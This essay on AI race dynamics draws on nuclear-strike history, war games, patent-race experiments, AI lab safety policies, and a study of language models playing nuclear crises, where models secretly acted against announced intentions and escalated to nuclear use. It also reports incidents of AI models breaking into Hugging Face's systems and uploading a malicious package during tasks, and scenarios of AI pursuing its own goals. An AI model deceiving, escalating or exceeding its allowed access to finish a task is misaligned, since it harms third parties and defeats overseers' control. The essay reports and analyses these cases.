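**China.** In the early 1960s the United States expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. Kennedy thought China's ideology and form of government would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists the options Kennedy's government considered, including striking Chinese nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, without success. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the following month.

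Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the expected military costs. The United States was also in an unusually secure position, because China would still be far weaker even with a few bombs. In the two-period model of war, waiting barely lowered America's chances of winning. China then built a small arsenal slowly and promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and within eight years an American president visited Beijing. Kennedy's fear looks exaggerated in retrospect, although he had no way to know that.

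**Iraq.** Israel faced a more threatening change, since a single nuclear bomb could destroy much of so small a country. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so Iraq would have struggled to use it for weapons without being noticed. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

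Scholars still argue over whether Israel's attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. The attack did end French help, as Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. But Iraq then replaced the reactor, which inspectors could visit, with a secret programme to enrich uranium. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some because it did not know they existed.

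**Iran.** Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) notes that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Iran did have more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

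Estimates of the damage differed widely. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, Israel's atomic energy commission spoke of a delay of many years, and the Pentagon said one to two years. An early American intelligence report put the delay at perhaps a few months. These were mostly claims by governments with an interest in the answer. Later American assessments are more useful because they compare how long Iran would need to make a bomb before and after the strikes. It needed about three to six months before and about nine to twelve after, according to Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The strikes therefore gained something like six months.

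The United States and Israel began a second, longer war on 28 February 2026, but by May it had not changed the estimate, partly because American forces mostly hit other targets. The true delay could be longer. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told the same reporters that Israel's killing of leading scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

The attacks also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. In November 2026, it still could not say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, but the bombing started first. CNA's *IAEA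 increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran may also have become more intent on building nuclear weapons. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had renounced them, and an Israeli attack killed him at the start of the 2026 war. American intelligence agencies believe that his son and successor is far more interested in building them, according to a New York Times story excerpted in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026). The son has never publicly called for a bomb, and nobody knows what his father would have done if Iran had not been attacked. Still, the two attackers now face a government that probably wants the bomb more and whose activities they are less able to observe.

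Delaney uses the same six-month delay in estimating whether China would sabotage American AI. Delaying Iran's nuclear programme that long took two air forces and the largest American conventional bomb, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Data centres are easier to hit than tunnels under a mountain, but the other differences all favour the defender.

### What the counts show

Individual cases like these can support almost any lesson, so it helps to look at all of them together. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They found that this was more likely when the two states had previously been in violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when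 their foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation had no detectable effect.

The estimate for earlier violent conflict is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* records that Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the original code on the original data. This rules out an arithmetic mistake, but it does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps found all the cases or correctly judged which plans were serious.

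The result about retaliation is surprising because governments often cite retaliation as their reason for holding back. In Fuhrmann's own survey, fear of the consequences helped dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and India dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it expected condemnation. Perhaps the expected consequences sometimes stop a frightened government from carrying out an attack, even though they seldom stop it from planning one. A statistical test could easily miss this effect because so few attacks have been completed. Leaders who were never frightened enough to attack may also prefer to cite the consequences as their reason for restraint.

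Most of the attacks took place during ongoing wars. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941: Israel's raid on Osirak and its destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a war. Their forecast proved wrong when Israel attacked in 2025, but their reasoning held up better, since the two countries had exchanged missile attacks the year before. They also predicted that bombing would achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had the experts to rebuild.

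*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines the effects of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful attackers struck long before a nuclear weapon was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. A government that feared a rival's AI would face the same problem, because the best time to attack would be years before anyone could show that the rival's lead would be decisive.

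### The cases nobody recorded

This history includes only episodes that were recorded and later released. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists twelve times when leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. Bennett warns that any such list will be biased and incomplete because governments keep the evidence secret, and he treats the known close calls as a minimum. He also doubts that case studies can estimate risk precisely, though they can trace how a decision came about, which a count of cases cannot.

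Secrecy hides aggressive plans, but restraint can be even harder to find. Suppose that 100 governments each see a rival about to overtake them. Ten attack, and these attacks are well known. Another 20 plan an attack but drop it, and half of these plans eventually become public. The other 70 never consider attacking. A historian who collects the known cases will find 20, half of which ended in an attack, although only 10% of the governments attacked. Cases of haste have the same problem, since historians have written far more about the missile gap than about weapons that governments could have rushed to build but didn't.

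Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1990 and then dismantled them. None of its neighbours raced to build their own, because none of them knew about the programme. It is publicly known mainly because the South African government chose to announce it in 1993.

Hindsight also distorts how we judge the recorded cases. We know that Germany had given up on a bomb by the end of 1942, but Rotblat, who badly wanted a reason to leave the Manhattan Project, needed two more years to be sure. It would be unfair to call the project's early haste an error just because the danger turned out to be small. The decision to continue after November 1944 is easier to judge, since by then the people in charge knew that Germany had given up.

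Bennett proposes to remedy this by looking for "negative cases", in which leaders faced a similar situation and did not seriously consider acting. For attacks on nuclear programmes, researchers can find some of these by listing every country that sought a bomb and checking which of its opponents did not attack its programme. Fuhrmann cites Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was on poor terms with Israel. Israel never bombed Algeria's reactors, which he thinks was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

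## War games and laboratory experiments

The organiser of a war game can count every run in which nothing happened, whereas historians can't count the governments that watched a rival catch up and never considered an attack. Simulations of races and crises have used experts playing governments and companies, paid volunteers competing for a prize, and language models playing national leaders. However, none of these players has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, and their decisions in the game don't put a real country at risk.

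### Experts in an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the advances on a "technology tree", which shows the earlier discoveries each advance requires. All teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others chose. A facilitator then works out the results and tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

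Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. They concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements that then came under strain. In one game, the American team led an effort to agree a treaty stopping the development of advanced AI. The Chinese team had been taking secret actions since the start and had built a powerful advantage in cyber operations. A treaty on AI development would not necessarily have limited that advantage, and the other teams could not easily have checked it.

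The lessons come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators. This is a reasonable way to find recurring storylines, but a poor way to measure how often a leading team spent time on safety or left its rivals alone, since people remember dramatic games best. Teams also gained leads through their own choices and some luck rather than by random assignment, so the leading teams may have been more aggressive from the beginning. Because one purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, its designers had some reason to build a world in which racing is dangerous.

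RAND runs shorter exercises in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers on the "day after" a development in AI. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

The scenario most relevant to the question of a lead is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six runs. Players first hear from American intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company wants government support and says it has already reached AGI, which would put the United States ahead.

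Players often wanted to help American developers go faster, by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They disagreed about what else to do. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

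So players who believed in a first-mover advantage also tended to favour haste and to accept more tension with China. It is harder to say whether the belief caused the aggression, because every group heard the same story. Predd and colleagues could compare players who held different beliefs, but not how similar groups behaved with a large lead, a small one or none. Someone who already favoured a hard line on China might find a first-mover advantage easier to believe in. The players also represented only the American side, so no Chinese team could respond to their recommendations with an attack or an offer.

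Six games would also reveal little about rare decisions. If a government with a lead attacked its rival in 5% of games, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no attack in six games and still an 11% chance of seeing none in 43.

Other games build on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes *AI 2027* as a scenario in which one company, OpenBrain, dominates the American race. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its best model is pursuing its own goals and shuts it down. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, so the newer scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. A game that starts from the older premise gives its leader more room for caution than any American company seems to have now.

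One player has described two games of the project's tabletop exercise. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The human players won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried one, while the American government and the companies behaved roughly as the players expected they would in reality. The AI systems won easily, which the player attributed to China having much less leverage.

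This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a pause by the laggard does little because only the most capable AI is dangerous. But there were only two games, and the AI's goals in this exercise depend partly on chance, because the player who controls it draws them from a set that includes harmless ones. More importantly, the organisers wrote the leader's caution into its role, so the games suggest what might happen if a leader chose to pause but are no evidence about whether it would.

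*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, reports that the crisis in RAND's exercises called for international cooperation, but players negotiated too slowly for it to help. The exercises did not involve a race with a clear leader, but slow negotiations would be a problem in such a race too, particularly if the lead were changing from month to month.

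### Paid volunteers in a patent race

Economists have studied leaders and laggards more systematically, using experiments in which participants race to invent something. Each participant pays for research in the hope of reaching a goal before a competitor. They play for small amounts of real money, and the experimenters can control who starts ahead.

A simple example shows why both sides might compete less hard when one has a lead. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and an extra round of research costs 2. If two competitors are level, the extra round might raise one's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3, so paying for it makes sense. If the gap is wide, the same research might change either side's chance by only 10 points, which is worth 1, so neither the leader nor the laggard has reason to pay for it.

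In more elaborate theories, the leader and the follower behave differently. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 model of a race with several stages, in which research may fail. The model predicts that the leader invests more than the follower, and that the race comes to resemble a monopoly as the gap widens. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race didn't approach a monopoly. Tied competitors did invest more as they neared the end, as the model predicts, but this may just reflect a more general tendency for people to invest more as they progressed. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

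*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports an experiment on races with no fixed end and more than one prize. In theory, a small change in the conditions determines whether competitors keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader while total research falls. Participants were much less sensitive to the conditions than the theory predicts. Most races moved towards entrenched leadership, and investment was highest when the rivals were close, according to the 2008 version of the paper.

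The best way to test how a lead affects effort is to assign one in an experiment. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired anonymous participants, started some pairs tied and others with one participant ahead, and varied how far they had to go. Everyone could see both positions. Participants put in the most effort when they were tied, less when they were ahead, and the least when they were behind.

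This partly agrees with the models of AI races. The volunteers competed hardest when they were level, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is more dangerous when the competitors are close and can see each other's progress. The model also assumes that a laggard is always ready to cut corners and overtake. If a laggard in an AI race instead gave up when far behind, the leader would have more time for safety than the model allows.

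The result is less helpful for understanding a laggard that gambles, the case that worried Stafford and colleagues. A follower in a patent race can keep its money by dropping out, and its rival's victory does it no further harm. The rules of a contest can also affect who tries hardest. When people searched for the best innovation and a leaderboard showed the top score, followers were more likely than leaders to pay for another search, though everybody searched less once the leader's score was high. The leader already had a result that might win, while followers needed a better one.

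None of these patent races included a choice between speed and safety. A leader that eased off saved money but couldn't use the time to make its invention safer, and nobody's research could cause a disaster that hurt both sides. A leader also couldn't use its lead to attack or subdue its rival. The experiments therefore support the claim that close competition makes people try harder, but they don't show what a leader would do with its lead if it had these options.

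Laboratory participants also earn too little for the fear of losing to matter much. In the models, the danger depends heavily on enmity, and anonymous strangers feel hardly any toward each other. Stronger enmity could make laggards less willing to give up, so these experiments may make a wide lead look safer than it would be between governments.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can play many more games than senior officials have time for, and can write out their reasoning at each step. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) placed several models in simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which the players could build reputations and deceive each other.

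Payne used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. One player led a state with 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other led a state with 347 warheads and 140 divisions. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities.

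After both sides had moved, the one that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference. A side that got five points ahead won outright. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
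|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when there was a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained even when it was losing, and it used nuclear weapons in only one of five games, including the game it played against itself in the total. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games. In a game called Regime Survival, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. One of the simulation's random accidents turned those strikes into an all-out nuclear war.

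GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in games with a deadline. If deadlines had made no difference and the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would have happened only about 3% of the time. Claude's opposite record adds little independent evidence, because three of its four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2.

The deadline games differed in other ways, however. Under the First Strike instructions, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. The Regime Survival instructions required models to consider all options, despite the taboo on nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Gemini, the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, did so by the fourth turn of a First Strike game that could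 have lasted for 15, so the wording probably mattered more than the deadline. A competition over mineral deposits is a better test of the deadline's effect, because nobody's survival was at stake in its instructions. In that scenario too, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its deadline games, and it won both.

These models behaved like the cornered laggard in Stafford and colleagues' analysis, whereas the volunteers in Kassab and Xie's experiment mostly gave up. The rules can explain much of the difference. A volunteer who stopped investing kept some money, but a model that was behind at the deadline lost everything, so it had no reason to hold back. A model could also win by launching an all-out nuclear attack alone, because the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose one on the same turn. Real governments would take the deaths from such an attack into account even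 if they won.

**Models that were ahead** sometimes became careful. In one game without a deadline, Claude had gained 2.28 of the five points it needed and decided to consolidate with conventional forces, partly to avoid the risk of nuclear threats causing a miscalculation. But a model that was ahead could also misread its opponent. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude expected nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

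To win that way, GPT-5.2 had to gain almost nine points in at most two turns. A lead that can disappear so fast is far from a decisive strategic advantage, and Claude's position was much less secure than it looked from the score. Payne did not deliberately vary the size of the lead. Both sides began almost level in territory, and their military strengths were broadly the same from game to game, so a large lead mostly resulted from how the models had already played. The games also covered only choices about rivals, and no model had to decide whether to spend time making a dangerous technology safer.

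**Restraint brought little benefit** in these games. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for doing what it said, and without a deadline it usually held back, so its opponents learned that they could safely push harder. Patell and Guest describe the opposite problem, in which nobody believes a promise of restraint. A state far enough ahead would have less to fear from being exploited, but a state with a modest lead might worry that reassuring a rival would also encourage it to push harder.

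That lesson is less general than it sounds because of how the games were scored. The more extreme action always gained territory, so a model that held back while its opponent escalated automatically lost territory. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats or attacks. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was a losing move. The rules also gave models a reason to use nuclear weapons, because a threat against cities gained much less territory until one side had carried out a nuclear strike.

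Payne also had the models play a rising power against a declining one, and reports that in every such game they reasoned about acting before their chance disappeared, as the governments do in the two-period model of war. But Claude's explanations refer to an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again", so the models may have been repeating what they had been told. Gemini's talk of using its unpredictability as a weapon may also have come from the scenario, because Payne's character description made one of the two leaders unpredictable.

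The choice of model mattered as much as the scenario. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn of a power-transition game and finished it in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played an alliance crisis for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two games are not directly comparable because the scenarios differed, but the alliance crisis also escalated to nuclear use when Claude played against GPT-5.2. Newer models have replaced all three models and may play differently.

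The models are also poor stand-ins for human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. A government that asked such a model whether to use its lead might get quite different advice depending on whether the question mentioned a deadline.

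## What AI developers have promised and done when ahead

The companies building the most advanced AI are the closest real-world counterparts to the leaders in the models and games. None has a decisive strategic advantage, but the largest have written down how their precautions depend on their competitors. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back AI models or discoveries.

### Anthropic's promise to slow down if it leads

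Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. In an appendix to the July 2026 version, Anthropic makes commitments for three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
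- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work if it has to.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Under the first commitment, Anthropic's policy is to use a lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but only if the lead is in highly capable AI. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic was still well short of the first condition in August 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

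Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its rivals keep secret, so the first commitment would not apply if Anthropic were ahead but unsure of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, accepts that it is very hard to know how capable competitors' internal models are or how well competitors protect them. He sees these commitments as a signal of the company's intentions and doesn't expect them to solve the coordination problem.

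The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but this leaves it free to decide at the time, when the pressure to continue would be strongest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts corners when the race is close, so Anthropic has promised caution where it has the least to lose by slowing down.

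### The pause commitment it replaced

Anthropic's earlier promise was stronger. From September 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exceptions grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

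The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because the weaker standard now applies by default instead of the stricter one. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, so the change affects only future models.

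Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky has defended the decision in more detail. He believes that keeping the old promise would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by governments, which it could not have done in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He also thinks the policy gave staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. He expects that if Anthropic had paused alone, it would have looked alarmist and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry poorly, because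 some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw. Like Anthropic's view of talks with China, this is a reason to get ahead before asking others to slow down. But a company that will ask only once it is ahead can always decide that its lead is still too small.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they think a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that Anthropic would not achieve the same effect by admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while justifying a release. They also argue that if Anthropic believes this is a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

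Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but says that people had relied on it. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Earlier, according to people he quotes, Anthropic employees had assured others that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. This history makes Patell and Guest's problem worse, because a company that has revised its promises under competitive pressure will find it harder to convince anyone of how it would use overwhelming power.

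Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic as arguably in the lead when it gave up the pause commitment, the opposite of what one would expect if being ahead made companies more cautious. The comparison is imperfect, though, because any lead was small and the promise had become harder to keep. Karnofsky says that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. In 2023 those thresholds were further away, so promising to stop at them demanded little of the company.

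### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, according to the text kept by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a promise like this would let the leader take every precaution, because nobody would be trying to overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to deserve its help.

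*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out this promise. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead expects periods in which the company will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI could still slow down under this approach, but it would do so alongside its competitors, without giving up its place. The new principles don't explicitly cancel the charter. But Altman acknowledges that OpenAI is now a much larger force in the world, and it has far more to lose by stepping aside than it did as a young non-profit in 2018.

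In a blog post, Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things (quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). He proposes sharing the technology widely so that no one has the ring. This is a case against anyone holding a decisive advantage, but it also suits OpenAI, which sells AI to as many people as possible.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced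 it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less explicit. It says that some precautions protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider what similar models are already publicly available. If those models have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own model probably adds little risk.

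| Developer | When it is ahead | When a close rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delays highly capable models until it can argue that it has contained the risk, or until its lead is gone | Makes no specific promise |
| OpenAI | Applies its full safeguards | May lower them, but must say so and stay safer than the rival |
| Google | Can't point to an equally capable public model to excuse a release | May count the rival's model as a reason that its own adds little risk |

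In their written commitments, all three companies hold themselves to a higher standard when they are ahead, because a company with the only model of its kind can't argue that the danger already exists. This is some evidence that developers themselves expect a lead to make caution easier.

The same reasoning becomes dangerous once several companies have similar models. Suppose one careless developer creates a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each further model with weak safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Five other companies could each truthfully call their own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk from 2% to 3%. OpenAI's conditions would limit this weakening of safeguards, because they require OpenAI to remain safer than the developer it is reacting to. They wouldn't prevent it, because OpenAI would only have to be safer than the least careful developer.

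### OpenAI's pause over Astra

In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. On 7 August OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

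OpenAI's pause extended beyond Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's work and the company had no spare chips, it would have about a sixth less computing power for everything else.

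These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But the breach and the test results explain them better than any lead it had over those competitors. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the critical level, whether or not a rival has one. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was urgent to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, which suggests that he expected competitors to catch up soon.

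The pause was also short compared with the time Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. Astra was in public use by November, so OpenAI could still earn money from the model it had held back.

Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in 2026. A restricted release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, and it delays some revenue. It gives up much less of a lead than a pause in development would, because the company can keep using the model in its research and selling access to customers it approves. Customers who are refused access still learn that the company has something its competitors may lack.

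Limiting outside access also does not prevent accidents inside the company. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

### The cryptography statement

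On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods, the algorithms affected or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

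Of these cases, this one comes closest to a capability that its owner could use for coercion. Someone who could break widely used cryptography might read a rival's messages or impersonate its officials. The two companies apparently chose to warn people instead, but they had good selfish reasons. Their own systems depend on the same cryptography, and they are hurrying to replace it by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. Using the weaknesses against anyone would also have been a serious crime.

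Both companies found weaknesses within months, so neither had the discovery to itself for long and each had reason to think that others would make it too. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing research. A weakness that a competitor will probably discover soon is less useful to keep secret and more dangerous to leave unrepaired. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat a discovery that it expected to have to itself for years.

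The companies announced no product based on the findings. They may have gained a reputation for responsibility, closer ties with the government and extra time to protect their own systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that Apple, Google and other large technology companies joined them in calling for faster adoption of stronger encryption, which should help everyone.

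They were cautious about publishing but did not slow their research. They cited an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Telling one government first also puts other countries at a disadvantage, because until everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems, the US government knows more than they do about how to attack those systems. During that time, the companies' restraint protects foreign rivals only if the government is restrained too.

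### Proposals to slow everyone down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them work for companies that could already slow their own research. By appealing to the government, they implied that they did not expect any company to do this alone.

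Amodei's September essay and its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, take the same approach. In the sequel he opposes a general pause but outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

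If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a single waiting period of 60 to 90 days would erase the two-to-three-month American lead that The Cipher Brief estimated. If the wait also slowed China, at the rate in the AI Futures Project's illustration, 90 days would shorten the lead by 45 to 60 days.

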